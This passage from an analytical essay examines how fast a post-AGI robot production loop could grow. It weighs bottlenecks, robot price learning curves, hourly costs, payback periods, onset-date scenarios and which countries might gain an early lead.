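Much of that energy goes into making panels that last for decades. A minimal system designed to last one year could repay the energy used to make it in about ten days. After adding the factories, construction time and transport, Binder estimates that the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month. That fits the slower end of Forethought's range, but the design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. He also thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, may limit growth more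 than energy does.

The designer of the Autofac argued in the comments on Binder's third part that he had missed the largest gain, from making everything smaller. A tiny economy could use part of its capacity to build full-sized goods. But some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up when shrunk, and nobody has worked out how much this would slow the whole economy.

### If 5% of the work stays human

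Both models assume that machines can eventually do everything. Binder thinks a few stubborn tasks wouldn't matter much, since output could still rise 20-fold with 5% of the work left to people. But that ceiling, which assumes that every product needs the human work in a fixed proportion, also works as a time limit:

| Work that only people can do | Maximum growth in output | Doublings before the limit |
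|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 |

With a doubling time of one year, an economy stuck at a 5% human share would reach its limit in a little over four years. After that, output could keep doubling every year only if the human share halved every year, to 2.5%, then 1.25%. Binder expects AI to have automated the final tasks by the time the limit is reached. That may be right, but the final tasks will be the ones that were hardest to automate, and removing the last few failures can take a long time, as it has with driverless taxis.

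The ceiling is lower if few people can do the remaining work. Suppose the last 5% is diagnosing faults in chip plants, and only enough people could learn it to double the current workforce. Output could then double only once, and training more specialists would become the slowest step in an otherwise automated economy.

Robot production has more room to grow than the economy as a whole because it employs few people now and could recruit from other industries. If robots did 95% of the work and the supply chain employed ten times as many people, production could rise 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. Tasks that can't be automated are therefore unlikely to stop the production loop in its first years, unless they need rare skills.

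The economists Jones and Tonetti give a more general version of the problem. In their model every task is essential, so even unlimited output from some tasks leaves total production finite. They call the slow tasks "weak links". How low the ceiling is depends on how easily the economy can make do with less of the human tasks. In a simple model of this kind, with equally important tasks and workers who can move freely,

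maximum growth in output = (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *h* is the share of tasks that stay human. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily other tasks can make up for a shortage. At *σ* = 0 they can't do so at all, and with *h* at 5% the ceiling is 20-fold. At *σ* = 0.5 it is 400-fold. Binder's figure is therefore the strictest case for an economy whose workers can all retrain. The ceiling exists for any *σ* below 1, though, and the objection succeeds if automation of the last tasks stalls.

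### Averages and scarce parts

Input-output tables describe the average plant in an industry as it was in 2017. Binder's estimate may therefore be too slow, because a new plant is usually better than an old one. But averages can also hide a shortage of particular machines, such as the grinding machines that make reducers, even when the machinery industry as a whole has ample output.

The problem is worst for industries that hardly exist yet. No table describes mass production of capable humanoids, so Binder combines existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. He assumes that a robot factory needs the same kind of capital as a car factory, which seems reasonable for the body of a robot. Errors in the mixture would have little effect on total growth, since robots are such a small part of output, but they could greatly change how soon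 the first hundred million robots arrive.

Chips are the most disputed case. A reader of the first part of the series argued that advanced chip production might be the main limit on doubling physical capital, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that an economy can make up for long construction times by starting more plants. But he admitted that he hadn't investigated in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger sector. His reply works if more spending can speed up expansion, but less well if the obstacle is the unwritten knowledge of experienced engineers, which figures for buildings and equipment don't include.

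### Diminishing returns

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* (2023) objects to explosive-growth models on mathematical grounds. Suppose output is proportional to *K*^*α*, where *K* is the amount of capital, including robots. If *α* is exactly 1, doubling capital always doubles output, and growth continues at the same rate. If *α* is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades.

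If *α* is below 1, growth eventually slows, but this can take a long time. If a constant share of output goes into new capital and wear is small, the growth rate is proportional to *K*^(*α* − 1). After capital has grown a thousandfold, the growth rate has fallen by about 29% if *α* is 0.95 and by half if it is 0.9. At 0.7 it has fallen by 87%, and the explosion is over long before that point. So *α* has to be close to 1 for explosive growth to last, but it doesn't have to equal 1.

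Binder has a good reason to expect a value near 1. Capital has diminishing returns today largely because the number of workers doesn't grow with it, and robots would remove that cause, though land, ores and fuel would still be limited.

### Ore, oil and permits

Mining is only about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is the most worrying of the main industrial metals. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that they would fall to 0.37% if the economy doubled and to about 0.15% if it grew tenfold. At around 0.1%, the remaining copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least 100 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses, though motors would be about 1.3 times as large. Under reasonable assumptions, poorer ores lower the growth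 rate by only about 0.02.

Fossil fuels are a larger problem. Building the capital for an economy four times as big would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate with plants running round the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, it would be 0.45, a doubling time of about a year and a half. One reader pointed out that four hours isn't nearly enough for reliable electricity, and Binder agreed, so giving up fossil fuels would slow growth by more than this, though it still seems unlikely to stop it.

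Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would absorb the first three doublings, because it would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, continued growth would depend on new wants or on governments and companies competing for power, as other commenters suggested.

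Governments could slow the loop by taking a long time to approve factories. In Binder's model, an average delay of two years for structures lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, so robot numbers double every 17 months. Materials go into a building gradually, so a two-year average delay corresponds to a project that takes about four years. Ordinary permit delays would therefore add months to each doubling, though a ban could slow the loop more.

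Binder thinks bans would fail because the profits would be enormous and some country would always allow the robots. Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They consider nine arguments against explosive growth and find most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they leave open how strongly regulators would respond and how tight the physical bottlenecks would be. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), likewise thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed very little about how likely it was.

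The argument that one permissive country is enough also has a gap. A country with 5% of the world's industry would need only 4.3 doublings to match today's world output, but Binder's calculation describes the United States, a large economy that can make almost everything for itself. A small country would have to import chips and machine tools for years before it could do the same, and the countries that had banned the robots could refuse to sell it those goods.

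## What the loop would do to prices and deployment

Robots can become much cheaper even if robots don't build them. A company that sells more robots can spread its research costs over more units, buy parts in bulk, and pay for moulds and special machines that a small producer couldn't justify. Lower prices attract more buyers, and the extra sales lower costs further. Solar panels became cheap this way, even though they don't build solar panels. Goldman Sachs expects a similar feedback from data, according to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones*. Robots record what they do at work, the recordings improve their software, and better software lets companies sell them for more jobs.

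The robot production loop would also make new robots cheaper, because robot labor would cost less than human labor, and it would increase the number of robots that factories can make.

Free robot labour in the assembly plant could lower robot prices by at most about 15%. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a market study by the consultancy Roland Berger, puts assembly, labour, overhead and energy together at about 15% of robot makers' revenue in 2035. By comparison, at a learning rate of 20%, one doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost of each robot by 20%.

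More of the labour is in the parts. Imagine that human labour makes up 60% of a robot's cost across the whole supply chain, and that robots take over all of it for a quarter of the wages. A $100,000 robot then costs $55,000. Robots at that price work more cheaply still, so the next ones cost about $48,000 and the ones after that about $47,000, where the price settles. In general,

final price = starting price × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *sr*)

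where *s* is labour's share of the cost and *r* is the initial cost of robot labour as a share of human wages. Nearly all the saving comes in the first round, because after that robot labour is only a small part of the price. Most of what remains is the 40% that was never labour, such as the return on machinery and ore deposits.

The loop would probably affect prices mainly by raising output. If ten doublings of cumulative production take ten years instead of twenty, the savings from experience arrive in half the time.

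### Todd's price estimate

A rough estimate from January 2025 by Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, shows how far ordinary learning could go. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and that factories make 10,000 a year. He takes a learning rate of 20%, the figure for solar power, from a range of 5 to 40% across industries. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so

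$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700

The result depends heavily on the learning rate. The last column below shows the price after 17 doublings, roughly enough to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

| Fall in price per doubling | After 10 doublings | After 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $41,800 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $16,700 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,250 |
| 40% | $605 | $17 |

Nobody could build a humanoid for $17, so a rate of 40% can't last that long. Todd's own long-run estimate is $2,000, based on the materials needed. A car costs about $10,000 to make and a humanoid needs about a tenth of the materials, which suggests $1,000. He doubles this because the parts for fine movements may stay hard to make.

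The cost of materials is a poor guide to the price of electronics, though. 龙 reports in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍* that Goldman Sachs estimates each humanoid will need $3,000 to $6,000 or more in chips, including at least $1,500 for computing modules. A capable $2,000 robot would need much cheaper chips or have to do most of its computing in a data centre.

Roland Berger expects manufacturers to make 10 to 30 million humanoids a year in 2035, at least as many as Todd's figure for annual production after ten doublings. It expects full-sized industrial robots to cost $20,000 to $30,000 by then, with $11,000 of parts, and simple ones to cost $8,000 to $10,000. Todd's $10,700 is therefore plausible for a small robot with a limited range of tasks, but it is perhaps half the cost of a robot that could replace a factory worker.

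### Prices and production costs in 2026

Some humanoids already cost less than Todd's estimate. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) lists Noetix's consumer robot Bumi at 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) and Astribot's industrial T1 at 89,900 yuan (about $13,300). Unitree has cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (about $4,400), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). But Leju's Kuavo robots sold for an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025.

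These machines can be cheap without being good workers. Unitree's $13,500 G1 is 127 centimetres tall and runs for about two hours on a charge, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026). The company has made 10,000 to 20,000 of them since May 2024.

Unitree's accounts also show that prices can fall much faster than production costs. Its average humanoid sold for about 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, a fall of 72%. The average production cost fell only 15%, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan. Most of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's margin, as the price went from about eight times the production cost to less than three times. The company sold different models in the two periods, so neither average tracks a single robot. But fitting Wright's law to Unitree's prices would give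 a far higher learning rate than fitting it to its costs.

EngineAI, a rival maker, claims a much larger saving. In TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), its chief executive says a humanoid for practical work cost more than a million yuan three years ago and now costs less than 100,000, or about $15,000. At a learning rate of 20%, a tenfold fall would require cumulative production to grow about 1,300-fold. That much growth is possible for an industry that began with hand-built prototypes, but the savings from switching to factory production happen only once.

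Goldman Sachs is much more cautious. El Cronista reports that the bank expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from $41,788 in 2025 to $30,804 in 2030 and $21,349 in 2035, while yearly shipments grow from about 14,700 to 6.5 million. Those figures imply that the price falls about 7% per doubling, close to the bottom of Todd's range. The average covers both cheap and expensive models, so the rate for any one design could differ. Goldman expects the most capable humanoids to still cost around $50,000 in 2035.

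### What an hour of robot work would cost

Todd also estimates the hourly cost of a robot. If a $10,000 robot works around the clock for three years, its purchase price comes to about 38 cents an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds another 38 cents, and electricity adds 3 cents. The AI would have cost about $10 an hour with OpenAI's most expensive model of the time. Todd expects AI to become three times as efficient every year, which would cut the AI cost to just over a cent an hour after six years. The total would then be about 80 cents an hour, or 20 cents for a $2,000 robot.

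Roland Berger's projection of about $2 an hour is consistent with this, since Todd's method gives nearly the same figure for a $25,000 robot. Todd's maintenance assumption looks weaker. He argued that a robot with only a three-year life wouldn't need much maintenance, and that repair shops would be as common as those for cars. One reader answered that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, some 22 times the American average, and might need repairs costing more than twice its price every year. Roland Berger reports that advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use, which supports the reader's point for hands at least.

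Repairs on the reader's scale would raise the hourly cost of a $10,000 robot to about $3. An American worker paid $30 an hour would still cost ten times as much, so Todd's conclusion holds even if his figure of "under $1" is too low. That conclusion depends on an hour of robot work replacing an hour of human work.

### Car factories and the first billion

Todd thinks demand at these prices could quickly reach a billion robots a year. He estimates how many factories could supply from the total weight of cars the world makes, about 90 million a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If converted car plants could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion could take less than five years, though possibly much longer.

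A comparison by weight reflects the size of the car industry but ignores the robot parts it doesn't make. At 22 reducers per robot, a billion robots would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times present output. Another reader of Todd's post objected more broadly that a car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers, and that precision parts and calibration would hold up robots for about 20 years. Unitree's output of more than 10,000 G1s contradicts his claim that such machines are still essentially hand-built, but nobody has yet built a supply chain for a billion similar machines.

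In a reply to Todd, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed that if people ran the expansion as they ran aircraft production in the Second World War, robot output might grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge and governments waiving red tape, he guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year. He found it easier to imagine this going faster than slower.

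Todd broadly agreed. He expected profit margins of 90 to 99% at first, which would give companies a huge incentive to expand, and thought a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence was plausible. But he noted that wartime industry hadn't grown tenfold a year for five years in a row. Denain and Rivière's figures support this. Going from 10,000 to a billion would take about 11 years at the yearly multiplier of 2.8 they give for American fighter planes, and seven and a half years at the 4.65 they give for synthetic rubber.

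The one-year guess is harder to test because nobody has seen a superintelligence run a factory. To meet it, yearly production would have to double about every 26 days, starting from the 54,000 or so humanoids likely in 2026. Binder's shortest doubling time for a whole solar-powered economy is between ten days and a month, and it requires equipment that nobody makes yet. His limit doesn't rule the guess out, because robot production could outpace the rest of the economy for a while by taking over existing plants and materials. But nearly all the growth would have to come from converting those plants, with little time to build new machine tools.

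### Payback after breakdowns and supervision

Companies also won't buy robots by the million unless the savings cover the price. The table starts from Binder's six-week payback for a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker, then adds assumptions that make the robot worse, with each row keeping those of the rows above it. Savings are averaged over all 168 hours of the week.

| Added assumption | Saving per hour | Payback |
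|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $30.00 | 6 weeks |
| Works at half human speed | $15.00 | 12 weeks |
| Runs only half the time | $7.50 | 24 weeks |
| Maintenance costs a third of the price each year | $6.36 | 28 weeks |
| One $30-an-hour supervisor for every ten running robots | $4.86 | 37 weeks |

A nine-month payback would still satisfy most factory owners. The payback time depends more on how many robots one person can supervise than on the robot's price. If one person could supervise only four robots, payback would take 68 weeks. With two robots per person, the robots would never pay for themselves, because the supervisor's pay would cancel the whole saving. Companies therefore gain a great deal from robots that need help less often.

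Installation costs matter even more. McKinsey's Ani Kelkar gave a ratio of five dollars of safety systems and infrastructure per dollar of robot. At that ratio, the full cost is $180,000 and payback in the last row takes more than four years, longer than the three years Todd expects a robot to last. With one dollar of installation per dollar of robot, payback takes about 17 months.

Whether a robot pays for itself also depends on wages. If the worker and the supervisor each cost $6 an hour instead of $30, the robot in the last row would save only about 6 cents an hour and would never pay for itself. This matters for the production loop because most humanoid factories are in China, where labour is cheaper than in the United States. Robots would have to get better, or much cheaper, before they made financial sense there.

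### What the onset date changes

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose factories are making 3 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the top of the range Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a demand shock. Suppose also that yearly production then doubles every two years until onset and every year afterward. Reaching a billion a year takes 8.4 doublings.

Without the loop, production reaches a billion a year in 2047. With onset at the end of 2032, it gets there in 2040, and with onset at the end of 2040, in 2044. An eight-year delay in onset therefore costs about four years, because production keeps growing at half the speed while everyone waits. More generally,

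years lost = delay in onset × (1 − doubling time after onset / doubling time before)

as long as production hasn't reached the target before the later onset. Other doubling times for yearly production give these dates:

| Doubling time before onset | After onset | Onset end of 2032 | Onset end of 2040 | No loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 2040 | 2044 | 2047 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
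| 2 years | 18 months | 2044 | 2046 | 2047 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 2040 | 2046 | 2056 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2036 | 2039 | 2039 |

The onset date matters most when ordinary growth is slow and the loop is fast. In the last row, production reaches a billion a year before the later onset, so a loop starting then makes no difference. Models of an automated economy mostly give doubling times between one and three years, which suggests that the loop might not speed up growth at all if humanoid production were already doubling every year.

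The scenarios probably overstate the benefit of an early onset, because they assume growth speeds up immediately. Todd told a reader that a robot workforce might not have a huge effect at first, since companies could still hire plenty of people. If each robot takes 100 hours of human labour across the supply chain, making 6 million a year takes 300,000 people, and a large country could find that many. Making 96 million, the output at the end of 2040, takes 4.8 million people, and making a billion would take 50 million. Robot labour would help earlier if it relieved a particular shortage, such as a lack of people who can build and run gear-grinding machines.

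Published market forecasts vary so much that they barely constrain the starting point.

| Humanoids a year | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 890,000 | 6.5 million | |
| Roland Berger | 1 to 3 million | 10 to 30 million | 30 to 60 million |
| Interact Analysis | | Over 700,000 | |
| Berg Insight | | | 26 million |
| Illustration without the loop | 3 million | 17 million | 96 million |

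The Interact Analysis figure comes from Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* (2026) and the Berg Insight figure from AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). The estimates for 2035 differ by a factor of about 40 and are also unstable. Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its 2035 forecast fourfold, to 1.4 million, after the cost of materials fell by 40%, and has since raised it again to 6.5 million.

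Goldman's figures imply that yearly shipments double about every 21 months in the early 2030s, close to the two years assumed in the illustration. Roland Berger expects growth to slow after 2035, with shipments doubling every three to five years, so without the loop they may reach a billion a year later than the illustration's date of 2047. If the illustration started from Goldman's 890,000 robots in 2030 instead of 3 million, shipments would reach a billion a year three and a half years later without the loop, and less than two years later with the loop running from the end of 2032.

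### From the factory gate to useful work

Newly built robots can sit idle while they wait to be installed. If the stock doubles every year and installation takes a year, only half of all robots are at work at any time. If the stock doubles every two years and installation still takes a year, 71% are at work. The faster the loop runs, the larger the share of robots that a fixed installation delay leaves idle.

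Safety approval is one such delay. Roland Berger finds that existing rules cover robots behind fences and arms with predictable tools, while a humanoid can walk around, change its height and pick up something sharp. It expects international standards to take at least two to three years, and nobody has settled who is liable when a robot's AI causes an accident. Robots in a closed factory avoid some of these problems, so the production loop could begin while robots for shops and hospitals were still awaiting approval.

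Todd adds that institutions may demand better-than-human performance, as they do for self-driving cars, and that a political backlash could ban robots from many jobs. He also expects much lower demand if the robots work badly. For example, the owner of a Unitree robot dog says in Understanding AI's *I spent $4,000 on a robot dog from China* that it is useful for "not much". It walked two miles to his office without trouble, but on the uphill walk home it either ran out of power or overheated, and collapsed within sight of his front door.

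Batteries also limit humanoids. Roland Berger gives a running time of two to eight hours per charge and an industry target of 16 hours by 2028, and warns that charging in under an hour wears batteries out sooner. Factories can swap batteries, so short running times mainly add cost rather than prevent use. For a large fleet, power supply matters more. A billion robots drawing 0.3 kilowatts around the clock would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, a little under a tenth of the world's current electricity generation, before counting the data centres that run their AI. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI, so robots could outgrow their power supply if their numbers doubled every year.

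Repairs compete with new production for the same parts. If robots last three years and yearly production doubles every year, an eighth of new robots replace old ones. If production doubles every two years instead, the share is 35%. Once production stops growing, all of it goes into replacement, and producing a billion robots a year can sustain a fleet of only three billion.

Prices may also rise before they fall. Binder expects a bidding war for machinery and workers after AGI, which would make physical goods more expensive in the short run. While robots are scarce, their price would depend on how much they can earn rather than on what they cost to make. Even the half-speed robot with a supervisor in the payback table saves about $128,000 over three years, so a factory could pay far more than $30,000 for it. In 2023, Unitree charged eight times its production cost for robots that could do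 much less. High prices would keep robots out of homes and small firms, but they might also bring onset forward, because the buyers who could pay most would include chipmakers and robot manufacturers short of workers.

### Who would gain from an early lead

Binder argues that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The illustrative scenarios give a larger gap. If two countries start with equal robot production, and one reaches onset at the end of 2032 and the other at the end of 2040, the first will be making 16 times as many robots a year when the second reaches onset. The ratio stays at 16 if both then double production every year. It shrinks if the leader runs short of energy, materials or buyers first, or if it sells robots and machine tools to the follower.

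Binder thinks a lead in production would also bring military power. An automated country would need no workers to make weapons and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small population would no longer be a weakness. Governments would also depend less on their citizens for taxes and military service, and he fears they might then ignore those citizens, as some oil-funded rulers already do. The factories that make weapons could instead build homes and hospitals, and he considers that choice political.

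China has the early lead in production, and its makers shipped about eight in ten humanoids in 2025. Roland Berger reports that American rules on information technology could exclude Chinese suppliers from 13 critical components, and that such restrictions double or triple the cost of critical parts. JPMorgan nevertheless expects the United States to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035, according to Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*. The 2030 figure would be 34 to 45% of Goldman's forecast world total for that year.

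Early robot makers could earn very high margins while supply was short, but Unitree's shrinking margin suggests that competition can remove them within a few years. The gains for companies that buy robots look modest under Goldman's assumptions. If carmakers bought humanoids for $20,000 to $60,000 each and automated 10 to 50% of the tasks the bank considered, their operating margins would rise by one to six percentage points. Goldman adds that the gain could be smaller if carmakers passed some of the savings on to car buyers.
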